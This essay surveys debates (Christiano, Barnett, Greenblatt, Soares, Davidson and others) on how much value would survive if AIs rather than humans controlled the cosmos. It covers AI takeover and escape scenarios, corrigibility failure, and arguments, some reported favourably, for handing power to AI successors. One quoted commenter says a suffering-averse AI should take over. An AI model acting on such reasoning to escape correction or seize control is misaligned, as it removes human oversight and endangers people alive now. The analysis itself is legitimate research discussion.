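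The first method produces an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. Suppose millions of galaxies of joy exactly balance a million galaxies of suffering. Adding one happy solar system would then raise the value of the whole future from that of extinction to that of a mostly great future. They also object to putting the bound on the difference humanity makes, because on such a view one option can be better than another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

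They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, and accept that this isn't intuitively obvious. Their conclusion implies that we should turn down many futures that seem wonderful, even if they were guaranteed, for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Someone who finds this unbelievable can treat it as evidence against fussy views. Easygoing views make up a small share of the possible views, but this is weak evidence against them, because the number of ways to construct a theory has little bearing on which theory is right. People often care what their own country achieves without first asking how much good exists elsewhere, and they could care about what humanity achieves in the same way.

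The logarithmic function also deserves more attention than it gets. Forethought sets aside functions of this kind because they seem to combine the problems of linear and bounded views. They make the value of a new settlement depend on what exists elsewhere, and they still favour tiny chances of sufficiently enormous value. But the second problem is mild in a finite universe. In the example above, all the reachable stars are worth only 2.6 times as much as the Sun, so someone guaranteed the Sun would refuse to gamble it for all of them if the chance of success were less than 38%.

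Even a utilitarian might get diminishing returns from resources in practice. Forethought suggests that a civilization aiming for total happiness might use its resources to search for a way to create infinite happiness. It would try the most promising ideas first, so each additional galaxy would add less to its chance of success. But a future that did this well would still have to be very unusual.

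People who are unsure which function is right could average the verdicts, but this assumes that the same amount is at stake on each view between extinction and the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal credence to a linear view, on which common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001, and two bounded views, which each give it a value of 0.8. The average is about 0.53. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On hearing this, someone who averaged in this way would have had to make the linear view less than a billionth as influential as before in choices about outcomes of a fixed size, which seems absurd.

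They think that fairer methods would let the linear view dominate most choices between good futures. One reply, which Forethought mentions, is that people with a linear view would most want influence in universes where people could create far more value than in ours. If people with different views divided up influence before knowing which universe they were in, those with the linear view might give up most of their influence in ours.

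If a near-best future is a narrow target, humans might miss it too, and the 100 points for human control already include that risk. Fussy values therefore make it important to get the details right, but they lower v only if AIs would, on average, do worse with the galaxies than people would.

### How satiable and linear values can share

People with different value functions may be able to divide the cosmos and all get nearly everything they want. Forethought imagines that most people have common-sense values, while a smaller group wants to maximise total wellbeing. If the majority turned the Milky Way into its utopia and the minority took all the other galaxies, the minority would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority would give up galaxies it had little use for. People with linear and logarithmic values can also share quite well. If the linear group took 99% of the stars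 and the logarithmic group took 1%, the linear group would get about 99% of the value it could have had, and the logarithmic group about 94%.

In Barnett's future, AIs with linear aims could have 99.99% of the universe while humans with satiable values were nearly content with the rest. Such a split gives both sides almost all they want, which also makes it attractive to offer AIs resources in return for cooperation. But humans with linear values would still lose almost everything unless the AIs happened to want the same things. These humans would do far better if the AIs had satiable aims, because the AIs might then be content with a galaxy or two and leave the rest to people.

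Sharing is much harder between two groups with linear values, since neither can use a galaxy the other is using. They might still agree to create something both value. If one group wants bliss and the other wisdom, for example, they could create beings that are both blissful and wise. But Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* calls mutually beneficial trade between linear groups much less likely. If each group has a very specific idea of the best use of matter, a compromise may be nearly worthless to both. Trade can even be harder when values seem similar. Two people who both care about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

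Groups with modest needs can also want the same thing. If humans and AIs both wanted the Earth, billions of other galaxies would be little help. Some environmentalists might want nearly all of space to remain untouched. That would take few resources but leave almost nothing for anyone who wanted to settle space.

Positional goods cause a different conflict, because their value depends on having more than someone else. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Two such rivals can't both get what they want, however large the universe is. People who mainly wanted humanity to be the leading civilization would have the same problem with AIs, and no share below half would satisfy them.

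Wealth may also reveal desires that people hardly notice now. Once someone has met her ordinary needs, she will spend the rest on whatever has the slowest diminishing returns, which could be helping others but could also be longer life, more copies of herself or shrines in her honour. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that return. This is only weak evidence about people with whole galaxies, but it suggests that being rich doesn't by itself make people generous. The timing of a bargain also matters, because people who would settle for a comfortable planet today might drive a much harder bargain over the remaining stars after a century of comfort.

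Threats could spoil arrangements that would otherwise satisfy everyone. Suppose one group hates animal suffering and another doesn't care about it. The second group could threaten to create huge numbers of suffering animals unless the first handed over its galaxies. The first group loses its galaxies if it gives in. If it refuses, the second group may carry out the threat and create suffering that nobody wanted for its own sake. Decent groups may be especially vulnerable because they are less willing to make threats of their own.

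Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* recommends moral tolerance, democracy and global governance, among other things, to encourage compromise. Forethought is unsure whether all the parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last. It would need to be very reliable to protect people who apply the bounded function to good and bad separately, because for them a threat carried out in a single distant solar system could cancel much of the value of everything else.

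## Estimating what AI control of the cosmos would be worth

For anyone with linear values, the small share that humans keep after losing the cosmos is worth very little, so the size of the loss depends on what AIs do with the rest. Retained value, v, then depends mostly on how good the AIs' use of the galaxies is compared with the use people would have made of them. Estimates of v run from below zero to roughly 1. All of them are guesses, because nobody has observed how AIs use resources on this scale, but we can examine why they differ.

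### When an AI would be a good successor

Paul Christiano raised the question in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He began by distinguishing whether an AI's own welfare matters from whether the universe would be better if the AI achieved its aims. People often confuse the two. We shouldn't mistreat a conscious AI, but that doesn't mean we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. Similarly, a cruel man's suffering matters even if he would make a terrible ruler.

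Christiano thought an AI's aims matter far more to the long-run future than its experiences do. An AI pursuing an unrelated goal might happen to fill space with conscious beings, but he expected little value from this because nobody would be trying to make their lives good.

Many people imagine AIs as humanity's children, who would spread through the galaxies making strange art of their own. Christiano thought it was just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies and maximizing profit, or some distorted descendant of profit. He considered neither comparison accurate, but he worried that companies would soon be able to design AIs to attract sympathy. An AI with a corporation's aims might then seem more human than actual humans, and anyone who objected to giving it power would look like a moral monster.

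Christiano also thought that an unaligned AI could be a good successor, though some colleagues disagreed. Suppose programmers simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand over control. Nobody has aligned these beings with human wishes, but if they came from the same range of possible civilizations as we did, Christiano thought they would be particularly likely to use the universe well. He doubted that small changes, such as making the simulated planets 10% smaller, would make much moral difference.

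If every civilization did this to avoid a 10% risk of extinction, they would in effect swap worlds. Selfish civilizations could exploit this by accepting a new world without giving up their old one. Christiano therefore suggested testing whether the simulated beings would make the same offer to others, and handing over control only if they would. If one civilization in ten passed, finding one would take about ten times as much simulation. He added that we might be in such a test ourselves, which gives even selfish people a reason to be generous.

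Commenters doubted that the test would work. Predicting what aliens will do at the decisive moment, without simulating their whole civilization, requires understanding alien societies, which may be as hard as building an aligned AI. Christiano called the plan insane and hopelessly impractical as a way to build AI, but it still supports his more modest point that an unaligned AI could have a v close to 1.

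One reader objected that the simulated civilization would be a good successor only because it shared our values. This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "aligned". Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, and an AI can care about much of what its operators care about without trying to do what they want.

He counted an AI as a good successor only if he would rather hand it the universe than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction scores 0 and an aligned AI scores 1, a good successor needs a v of at least 0.9. For unaligned AIs in general, he guessed that their own flourishing would recover about 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to align them. He said that further thought could lower this to 0% or raise it above 90%.

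An average of 25% could mean that a typical unaligned AI would be a quarter as good as an aligned one, or that one in four would be just as good and the rest worthless. In the second case, it would be extremely useful to know which AIs were the good ones, and Christiano thought that finding out might be the most important open problem in moral philosophy.

Even so, he would choose an aligned AI over an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. People with an aligned AI can think for as long as they like and still hand over the universe later, but they probably couldn't take it back from an unaligned AI. If people reliably used this option well, v could never be above 1, because they would hand over control whenever AIs would do better.

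Matthew Barnett objects that this argument arbitrarily favours the values of the human species. He argues that people alive now will lose control anyway, either to later generations or to AIs, and that with AIs they might at least live much longer first. Greenblatt defends the option but accepts that it is valuable only to someone who expects humanity to use it reasonably. Someone who expects humans to ignore good arguments for a handover could still put v above 1.

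### Barnett's argument that AIs might do as well as people

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett argues that total utilitarians have no strong reason to prefer human control, because they want the universe to contain as much happiness or as many satisfied preferences as possible, no matter whose. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the galaxies empty, but AIs that replaced us would probably build a civilization. Barnett therefore thinks it is a mistake to apply Bostrom's argument about wasted galaxies to AI without first asking what that civilization would be like.

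Barnett starts with consciousness. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it is unlikely to be rare. He adds that leading theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and that AIs could process information in the same way as animals. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once.

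A conscious AI might also get satisfaction from achieving a goal that seems pointless to us. Barnett doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is worthier in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but satisfying either desire could be good for the one who has it. On views that value satisfied preferences, the AI might not even need to be conscious.

Barnett's next premise is that AIs won't have random aims. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, so they learn human ideas about what is valuable. He accepts that an AI could understand these ideas without sharing them, but he expects even unaligned AIs to have moral preferences that roughly resemble ours.

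The third premise is that human values aren't very utilitarian. Few people try to create as many happy beings as possible, and birth rates are falling. People do breed large numbers of conscious creatures, but mostly for food. Many would rather preserve wild habitats than reduce the suffering of the animals in them. AIs with less attachment to nature might build data centres on the same land and fill them with happy minds.

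Finally, Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. The AIs working for them would then be conscious mainly if conscious workers were more efficient. The same would be true in an economy producing goods for AIs, so he sees no reason for human consumption to create more consciousness as a by-product than AI consumption would. A small population of very rich humans might also contain less happiness than a much larger population of poorer AIs.

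Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of aligning AI is very uncertain and plausibly about neutral, so v could be about 1, or possibly higher. But he isn't only a total utilitarian, and he strongly supports alignment for the sake of people alive now.

### What people might do on purpose

Greenblatt replied that Barnett was focusing on the wrong source of value. He expects nearly all the value that matters to a utilitarian to come from someone deliberately creating it, whoever is in control. A computer running the best experiences anyone can design could produce vastly more value than the same computer running an economy. We should therefore ask what altruistic people and altruistic AIs would do with enormous resources after thinking carefully about it.

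On this view, it matters much less that most people aren't utilitarians. Greenblatt imagines that people with 10% of the wealth reflect on ethics and want to do good on the largest possible scale, while the rest compete for status. The status seekers might buy land on Earth or the most attractive stars, and sell the remaining resources cheaply to the altruists. He expects more than half of the resources under human control to go to whatever careful, altruistic reflection recommends. He points to the large sums that rich people give away, but this is weak evidence because billionaires seem to keep most of what their wealth could earn.

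Greenblatt also expects thoughtful humans to end up with values fairly close to his. He expects less agreement with AIs, because current training may leave them with complicated and distorted aims. Even if an AI wanted to create good experiences, the ones it considered best might be worth a hundredth as much to him as the ones he considers best, for the same amount of computing.

Barnett answered that happiness is equally valuable whatever the motive behind it, so an AI that gives itself an intensely good experience adds as much value as an altruist who creates the same experience for someone else. Greenblatt replied that selfish people would create far fewer happy beings, because about ten billion humans can use only a limited amount of computing for their own enjoyment. He also thought that current training was more likely to give AIs preferences about events in the world than about their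 own experiences.

A simple calculation shows how much this exchange matters. Suppose people and AIs each use half their resources for consumption and half to create value on purpose, and that consumption is equally valuable in both cases. If people's deliberate creations are worth 1 per star, v depends on the value per star of consumption and of AIs' deliberate creations.

| Value of consumption | Value of what AIs create on purpose | v |
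|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.01 | About 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | About 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | About 2% |

If consumption is as valuable as Barnett suggests, v can't fall below 50% in this example, even if everything AIs create on purpose is worthless. If Greenblatt is right about consumption, v is close to the value of what AIs create on purpose. Greenblatt is probably right that deliberate effort matters more, since people usually produce far more of something when they try to than when they do it by accident. But his reply doesn't show that AIs would try less hard than people, or aim at something worse.

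The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued for this second step. Suppose there are a million sets of values that someone with human moral concepts could have, and humans hold a thousand of them, including his. If an aligned AI gives every human set equal weight, his values get a thousandth of the total. If an unaligned AI's values are a random sample from the million, his values get a millionth on average. Human control is then a thousand times better for him, and for a utilitarian who reasons the same way.

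The thousandfold gap depends on assuming that values merely similar to Shah's are worth nothing. Shah doesn't believe that assumption, since he thinks broadly utilitarian values can survive some change. Barnett also asked why the argument shouldn't make us equally afraid of our grandchildren, since utilitarianism barely existed as a doctrine 500 years ago and might disappear again. Shah answered that he shares much more background with future humans than with AIs.

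They then disagreed about why anyone is a utilitarian. Barnett thinks creating good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of minds could arrive at, and that humans set a low standard that AIs could easily surpass. Shah thinks it matters that humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AIs may lack. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and perhaps pleasure and pain evolved to make this possible. The main methods of training AI separate learning from acting. An outside procedure adjusts the AI after each attempt, and the AI needn't experience the reward. Shah gave roughly a 20% chance that an explanation of this kind is right.

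Barnett's octopus example is weaker if Shah is right, because octopuses also use one nervous system both to learn and to act. Shah still agreed that the value of alignment is very uncertain for a total utilitarian and could even be negative.

### How small differences in values could ruin the future

The most pessimistic estimates of v rely on the fragility of value. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future would be almost worthless unless it inherited human values in detail. He imagined that a mind that shared nearly all our values but never got bored might replay the single best experience everywhere until the end of time. A mind that cared about everything we do except conscious experience might fill the universe with art and discoveries that nobody enjoyed.

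Soares applied this reasoning to different successors in a 2022 essay, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. He ranked humans with friendly superintelligence first, followed by humans who never build it, a randomly chosen alien species and finally misaligned AI, and he expected a large drop in value at every step. He called his numbers rough and unstable, but they make his view easier to compare with others.

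Soares's odds imply that if humans never build superintelligence and no aliens overpower them, they have about a 14% chance of achieving at least 95% of the future's potential, a 68% chance of a lesser utopia, and only about a 1% chance of something worse than an empty universe. Assuming he isn't hugely mistaken about consciousness, he put the chance that many advanced alien species are sentient at between a quarter and a third. He was about 90% sure that fewer than 1% of hundreds of randomly produced superintelligent AIs would be conscious. He expected that AIs would, by default, turn the universe into tiny, repetitive structures of no value.

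He expected more from aliens because they would have evolved. Evolution favours creatures that spread over generations, and in doing so it may give them something like love or fairness. Developers instead train AIs to be good at chosen tasks, which he thought was less likely to produce anything we would value.

Soares denied that intelligence requires consciousness. He imagined a time machine that performs random actions and resets the universe unless the result contains enough paperclips. An observer in the surviving timeline would see apparently brilliant planning, although the machine never thought or felt anything. This shows that something can steer the future without experience, but it is weak evidence about AIs, which do learn and plan. AIs would have to learn and plan in finite time, and we don't know whether the most practical ways of doing that involve consciousness.

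Barnett's strongest reply is that AIs learn from human writing, so they start much closer to us than Soares's random minds. The fragility argument implies that starting close may not be enough, but it also makes human control look worse. Our descendants' values will change over millions of years, and losing a single value could ruin their future too. One reader of Christiano's essay thought his distant descendants' values might seem as ridiculous to him as making paperclips, so he would regret a universe of paperclip makers only slightly more than one run by those descendants. His view implies a high v because he expects so little from humans.

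Soares hopes people would steer such changes by their own ideals, as earlier generations did when they extended concern to foreigners and animals. He denies that favouring human values in this sense is narrow-minded. Someone can want the galaxies to contain many strange kinds of minds and still care whether those minds flourish or exterminate their neighbours. Tolerance of such minds is itself a human value, and an AI might not have it.

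Greenblatt takes a middle position. He thinks a fairly wide range of values would lead to a good future by his standards, so small differences in values wouldn't be disastrous. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest versions of the fragility argument, but he still expects AIs that take over to do considerably worse than people would.

### When AI control could be worse than nothing

An AI could also use the galaxies in ways that make them worse than empty. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, who have studied risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, describe how this could happen without any cruelty. Pain is widespread among animals, probably because it is a simple and effective way to guide behaviour. A superintelligence might find it useful for the same reason and build vast numbers of workers that suffer. Humans evolved to feel empathy for each other, but a single ruling AI might have none and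 might gain nothing from kindness.

How much suffering this would involve depends on what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI might create enormous amounts of suffering by accident. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a detailed model of oneself, accidental suffering would be rarer. A sufficiently intelligent worker might not need pain, because it could understand that something was dangerous and avoid it.

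An AI that nearly shares our values could be more dangerous than one that ignores us. One of Christiano's readers suggested that an AI devoted only to preserving the human species might be preferable to nuclear war. Another thought such an AI would be far worse than extinction, because it would have no reason to keep the people it preserved healthy or happy. Soares similarly argues that aliens who are conscious and care about experience could produce the best futures but also the worst, because they would deliberately create the things that matter most to us.

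Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, guesses that misaligned AI control would have negative value on average, although he is very uncertain. He gives some weight to ethical views that prioritize reducing suffering. He also worries about AIs influencing civilizations that they could never reach. If the AIs traded with some of these civilizations and threatened or manipulated others, the harm might outweigh any good they did here.

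Greenblatt thinks accidental suffering would be much less intense than the best experiences someone could deliberately create. He guesses that the worst possible use of a given amount of computing might be five times as bad as the best use is good. If an AI's v were otherwise 20%, measured against a universe put to its best use, devoting 4% of resources to the worst possible suffering would cancel all of that value. But if accidental suffering were only a hundredth as intense as the worst possible kind, filling the entire universe with it would subtract 5 percentage points. Giving suffering ten times as much weight would raise that to 50 points and make v negative.

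Negative values can affect the average even if they aren't the most likely result. If AIs produced a v of 0.5 in nine futures out of ten and −5 in the tenth, the average would be −0.05. Soares gives the very worst futures less than a 0.5% chance under any successor he considers, because he expects almost no mind to make things bad on purpose. The threats that could spoil bargains over the galaxies are an exception to this expectation.

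### Comparing the estimates

The published estimates are harder to compare than they look, because they start from different baselines.

| Person | Who controls the cosmos | Estimated value | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Unaligned AI | 25%, but possibly 0% or over 90% | Aligned AI |
| Greenblatt | AIs that take over | 10–30% | Human control |
| Greenblatt | Aliens | 50–90% | Human control |
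| Greenblatt, in another discussion | Humans | A loss of "like 1/3" | Greenblatt's own control, without trade |
| Greenblatt, in the same discussion | AIs that acquire most power | "more like 1/9" | Greenblatt's own control, without trade |
| Barnett | Unaligned AI built now | 15% | Aligned AI built now |
| Barnett | Aligned AI built in 100 years | 50% | Aligned AI built now |
| Barnett | Unaligned AI built in 100 years | 25% | Aligned AI built now |
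| Wei Dai | Misaligned AI | Below zero | An outcome with no value |

Greenblatt wrote that human control would lose about a third of the value of a future that he controlled himself, and that for AIs "it's more like 1/9 of the value". He more likely meant that AIs would keep a ninth than that they would lose a ninth, because losing only a ninth would make them do better than humans, and he had just said he would like their values less. Humans would then keep two thirds, and dividing a ninth by two thirds gives a v of about 17%, which is within his other range. If he meant instead that humans would keep only a third, v would be about 33%.

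Barnett's 15% can't be used as an estimate of v, because v covers only the long run and the 15% reflects everything he cares about, including people alive now and their communities. For the same reason, it doesn't necessarily contradict his argument that v could be about 1, which is about total utilitarianism. His figures for a century from now, when most people alive now would have died anyway, support this reading. There he rates unaligned AI at half the value of aligned AI instead of 15% of it. This evidence is only suggestive, since he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers.

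Barnett found it bizarre that Greenblatt would rate aliens above AIs, because developers train AIs on human data and at least try to align them, whereas nobody has tried to give aliens human values. Greenblatt replied that he was talking only about AIs that had succeeded in taking over, which suggests that the attempt to align them had failed. His 10–30% estimate may therefore be too low for misaligned AIs in general.

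Greenblatt also attributes perhaps half the value of misaligned AI control to acausal trade, which is trade between civilizations that can never communicate. An AI that cared nothing for happiness might create some for a distant civilization that valued it, expecting that civilization to create something the AI wanted in return. Greenblatt thinks such trade might add about 10% of the value of our universe and that threats would waste less than that. He says he is wildly uncertain about this. Someone who doesn't believe in acausal trade might cut his 10–30% to about 5–15%, assuming that trade also accounts for half of that range.

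If we take 20% as the middle of Greenblatt's range for how much value AI control would preserve, a non-violent loss would remove 76 of the 95 points he gives to the long run. This assumes that AIs that won control peacefully would be no better or worse than AIs that took it by force. Christiano's 25% would make the loss about 71 points. Either loss would count as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is losing half of expected value, but not if it is losing 90%.

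### An empty cosmos and one that aliens would reach

So far, a v of zero has meant a cosmos that nobody ever uses. But if humanity died out in some other way, aliens might eventually settle the galaxies that AIs would otherwise have taken. Greenblatt thinks misaligned AI control would be considerably better than leaving those resources unused forever, but probably somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilization from Earth, because aliens might make better use of them.

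On his figures of 70% for aliens and 20% for AIs, an abandoned cosmos is better than one controlled by AIs if aliens would eventually use more than about 29% of it. Across his ranges, that threshold could be anywhere from 11% to 60%. These figures leave out the galaxies that would move out of reach before aliens arrived.

The newcomers might also be AIs that had escaped the control of the aliens who built them. Soares estimated that if humanity never built superintelligence, there would be a 50% chance that evolved aliens would overpower us, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would do so, and a 20% chance that we would keep control. If evolved aliens and alien-built AIs arrived in that 50:30 ratio, and alien-built AIs were also worth 20%, the average newcomer would be worth about 51%, and the threshold would rise from 29% to about 39%.

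Nobody knows whether aliens would come. Soares argues that humanity seems to have appeared fairly early in the universe's history. This would make sense if life arises easily and spreading civilizations soon take every empty region, so that no new ones can arise later. But we see no sign of such civilizations, so he expects the nearest to be more than 100 million light years away. He suggests that the fate of everything within about 250 million light years of us might depend on what we do. That region is less than a hundred-thousandth of the volume that signals from Earth could reach, so on his account aliens would get most of the cosmos whatever happened here.

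This matters more for comparing AI risks with other risks than for comparing violent and non-violent losses. One of Christiano's readers concluded that an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone, because the war would leave the galaxies free for others. But AIs occupy the galaxies after both a violent takeover and a non-violent loss, so aliens would affect how those two compare only if they produced AIs that expanded or treated neighbours differently.

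### Handing over the universe on purpose

Some people welcome the prospect of AI successors. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AIs by reward, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He reasoned that no authority can make humanity act as one, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. He suggested we could choose to see these successors as our offspring and be proud of them.

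Even if Sutton's prediction is right, the successors might use the galaxies badly. Calling them offspring also repeats the comparison with children that Christiano questioned. AI successors could have aims ranging from friendship to making paperclips, and parents don't usually have to choose among children who differ that much.

Forethought makes a more selective proposal. It argues for handing control to AIs because they would make much better decisions than people on many important subjects, but it favours reflective AIs, which would revise their values in response to careful philosophical argument. It thinks that fixing something close to today's human values forever would probably lose almost all of the value the future could have. Someone could accept the handover but reject reflective AIs, or oppose any handover and still prefer reflective AIs if one were going to happen.

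This argument is little reason to worry less about misaligned AI. An AI can be excellent at philosophy without being willing to change its aims when it hears a good argument, and a successful handover depends on people being able to tell whether it is willing. One participant in the discussion with Greenblatt tried to work out what would make an AI a good successor. He found every standard he considered too easy to get slightly wrong, and decided that favouring humans was a reasonable rule most of the time. But Forethought's position does weaken the case for human control if people would use that control to make their present values permanent.

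Human control could also be worth less if people mistreated the AIs working for them. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it would be extremely difficult to avoid both mistreating them and the danger of unaligned AI. A future with safe but miserable AI workers might contain far more suffering than happiness. Greenblatt expects the welfare of working AIs to make up a tiny part of the total, because most resources would go to other uses. If he is wrong, v could be high merely because people had used the galaxies badly.

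## Which AIs would seize power by force

Estimates of v for misaligned AIs in general may not apply to a violent takeover, because only some misaligned AIs would attempt one, and those that succeed may not be typical. Greenblatt's range of 10–30% already allows for this, because he adjusts his expectations about an AI's values when it succeeds in gaining power.

How much a takeover should change our expectations depends on how much more likely AIs with bad aims are to use force than AIs with good aims. If both were equally likely to use it, we would learn nothing about an AI's aims from a takeover. If only AIs with terrible aims used force, a takeover would leave almost no hope that the AI would use the galaxies well.

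### Davidson's threshold

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares an AI that takes over the world with a person who uses AI to do the same. Davidson first compares the average AI with the average person, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, while developers mostly reward AIs for seeming helpful and kind. Developers can also monitor an AI far more closely than anyone monitors a growing child.

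A little evidence supports this first step. A commenter on the original LessWrong version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, mentioned experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. But the model had nothing to win or lose and was far less capable than an AI that could take over the world.

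However, the average person or AI doesn't seize power. Davidson pictures our uncertainty about values as two bell curves on a scale from worst to best, one for people and one for AIs. The AI curve has a higher centre but is wider, because we know roughly how much people differ, whereas future AIs might care about things no human has ever cared about. Those whose values fall below a certain point on the scale seize power, and the AI curve extends further below that point.

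The table uses invented scores to illustrate the effect and assumes that anyone who scores below 30 seizes power. The spread is the standard deviation, so about two thirds of cases fall within that distance of the average.

| | Average score | Spread | Share below 30 | Average score of those below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 10 | 2% | 26 |
| AIs, if they vary as little as people | 60 | 10 | 0.1% | 27 |
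| AIs, if we know much less about them | 60 | 30 | 16% | 14 |

In the last row, the average AI is ten points better than the average person, but the average AI that seizes power is twelve points worse than the average person who does. With the smaller spread, AI takeovers would be very rare, and the AIs that seized power would be about as good as the people who do.

The extra spread comes from our ignorance of AIs' values, so it doesn't require AIs to differ much from one another. Even if every AI were a copy of the same system, a takeover would be evidence that the system's values were near the bad end of the range we had thought possible.

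### Restraint and good aims

Davidson then corrects his own picture, saying that whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on how strongly it is inclined to cooperate and to respect property, law and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on what it ultimately wants. "All consequentialists want to take over," he writes, meaning that any agent that judges actions purely by their results could get better results with more power. This applies equally to an agent that wants to end disease and one that wants to make paperclips. One reader imagined a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, escaping from the company to save animals. Many people would admire that AI's aims even though it lacked restraint.

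A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Davidson thinks it would be only moderate evidence that the AI had worse aims. Developers try to instil both corrigibility and good aims, and they might fail at the first for reasons that don't affect the second. For example, some researchers think corrigibility is an unnatural trait for a capable agent, because almost any goal, even an excellent one, gives an agent a reason to resist changes to it.

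He expects strong selection among people too. Those willing to seize the world for themselves are probably unusually narcissistic and callous, and some might act out of sadism or revenge, motives he considers less likely in an AI. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. One participant in the LessWrong discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the same arguments, though with significant uncertainty.

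Another participant suggested that a human dictator would mainly ruin the places he could see, since few power-hungry people have strong preferences about other galaxies. Someone replied that an ambitious ruler might send machines to collect all the energy within reach so he could live as long as physics allows. The 100 points for human control already include the risk of such a dictator.

### A worked example

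A simple illustration, with invented figures, shows how much depends on Davidson's correction. Suppose that 60% of AIs have good aims. Of those, 10% lack restraint, while 30% of the other AIs lack it. Suppose also that every AI without restraint is equally likely to be the one that seizes power. Out of 1,000 AIs, the numbers are:

| | Good aims | Other aims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack restraint | 60 | 120 | 180 |
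| Have restraint | 540 | 280 | 820 |
| All AIs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

An AI that seizes power comes from the first row, so the probability that it has good aims is 60/180, or 1/3. Among AIs with restraint, the figure is 540/820, or about 66%. In general, if g is the share of AIs with good aims, a is the share of those that lack restraint, and b is the share of the others that lack it, then

P(good aims, given a seizure) = g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × b).

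If the two traits are independent, a equals b and the formula gives g. The figure then stays at 60%, and the takeover provides no evidence about the AI's aims.

The values of a and b affect the probability of good aims after a takeover only through their ratio. If 1% of AIs with good aims and 3% of the others lacked restraint, takeovers would be ten times rarer, but this probability would still be 1/3. Developers who reduced both percentages by the same proportion would therefore prevent many takeovers without making good aims more likely in those that still happened.

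The ratio could also favour AIs with good aims. An AI that cared deeply about suffering might feel justified in overthrowing governments that allowed it, while an AI with petty aims might not bother. If 20% of the good AIs and 10% of the others lacked restraint, the probability of good aims after a seizure would rise to 75%. One LessWrong commenter argued that an AI which disliked suffering and valued consciousness and truth should favour taking over, and might then exterminate people or reduce their numbers. Such an AI could still have what Davidson calls good aims for the long run, so a high probability of good aims does not mean that people alive at the time would be safe.

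Suppose that AIs with good aims have a retained value (v) of 0.9 and the others have 0.1. The average is then 0.58 across all 1,000 AIs, but 0.37 among those that lack restraint. On Greenblatt's weights, this difference is worth about 20 points, four times as much as he gives to everyone alive now.

The example leaves out how much an AI wants. An AI with satiable aims would gain little by risking a war, while one with linear aims could gain billions of galaxies. A seizure is therefore also evidence that an AI wants a lot, and such an AI is less likely to leave much for people. This matters most to those who would be content with a small share, because their losses depend on whether the AI leaves them that much.

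Killing could be further evidence of what an AI values. An AI that killed billions when it could have won with threats would show how little it cared about people. But an AI that killed because it was too weak to win otherwise might have the same ultimate aims as one strong enough to take over without bloodshed. The number of deaths partly reflects the AI's strength, so it isn't a simple measure of how badly the AI would treat the cosmos.

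### Why both failures might happen together

Several commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought a takeover would be stronger evidence that an AI has bad aims than Davidson allows. One argued that it would also be evidence that alignment is hard. If so, developers are more likely to fail both at instilling restraint and at instilling good aims, so the two failures would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

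As an invented example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, 90% of AIs have good aims and 2% lack restraint. If it is hard, 20% have good aims and 50% lack restraint. In either case, AIs with good aims are as likely to lack restraint as the others. Before any takeover, an AI has a 55% chance of having good aims. After a takeover, the chance falls to about 23%, because 96% of takeovers happen when alignment is hard.

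Davidson's correction is therefore sound, but it doesn't settle how the two traits are related. Someone might reasonably think the traits are independent in any particular world and still have to treat them as linked, because nobody knows which world we are in. The commenter who raised this objection expected alignment to get harder as developers trained AIs more heavily on achieving results. Another participant replied that developers could still control an AI's values through its training data.

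Davidson himself worries that AIs that learn mostly from automated tasks may acquire a desire to solve difficult problems, use resources efficiently or make progress every minute. None of these desires is malicious, but an AI that pursued them across billions of galaxies might create little that people would value. He still expects some training in kindness and honesty to survive, so he expects such AIs to create a good deal of value even if they waste large parts of the future.

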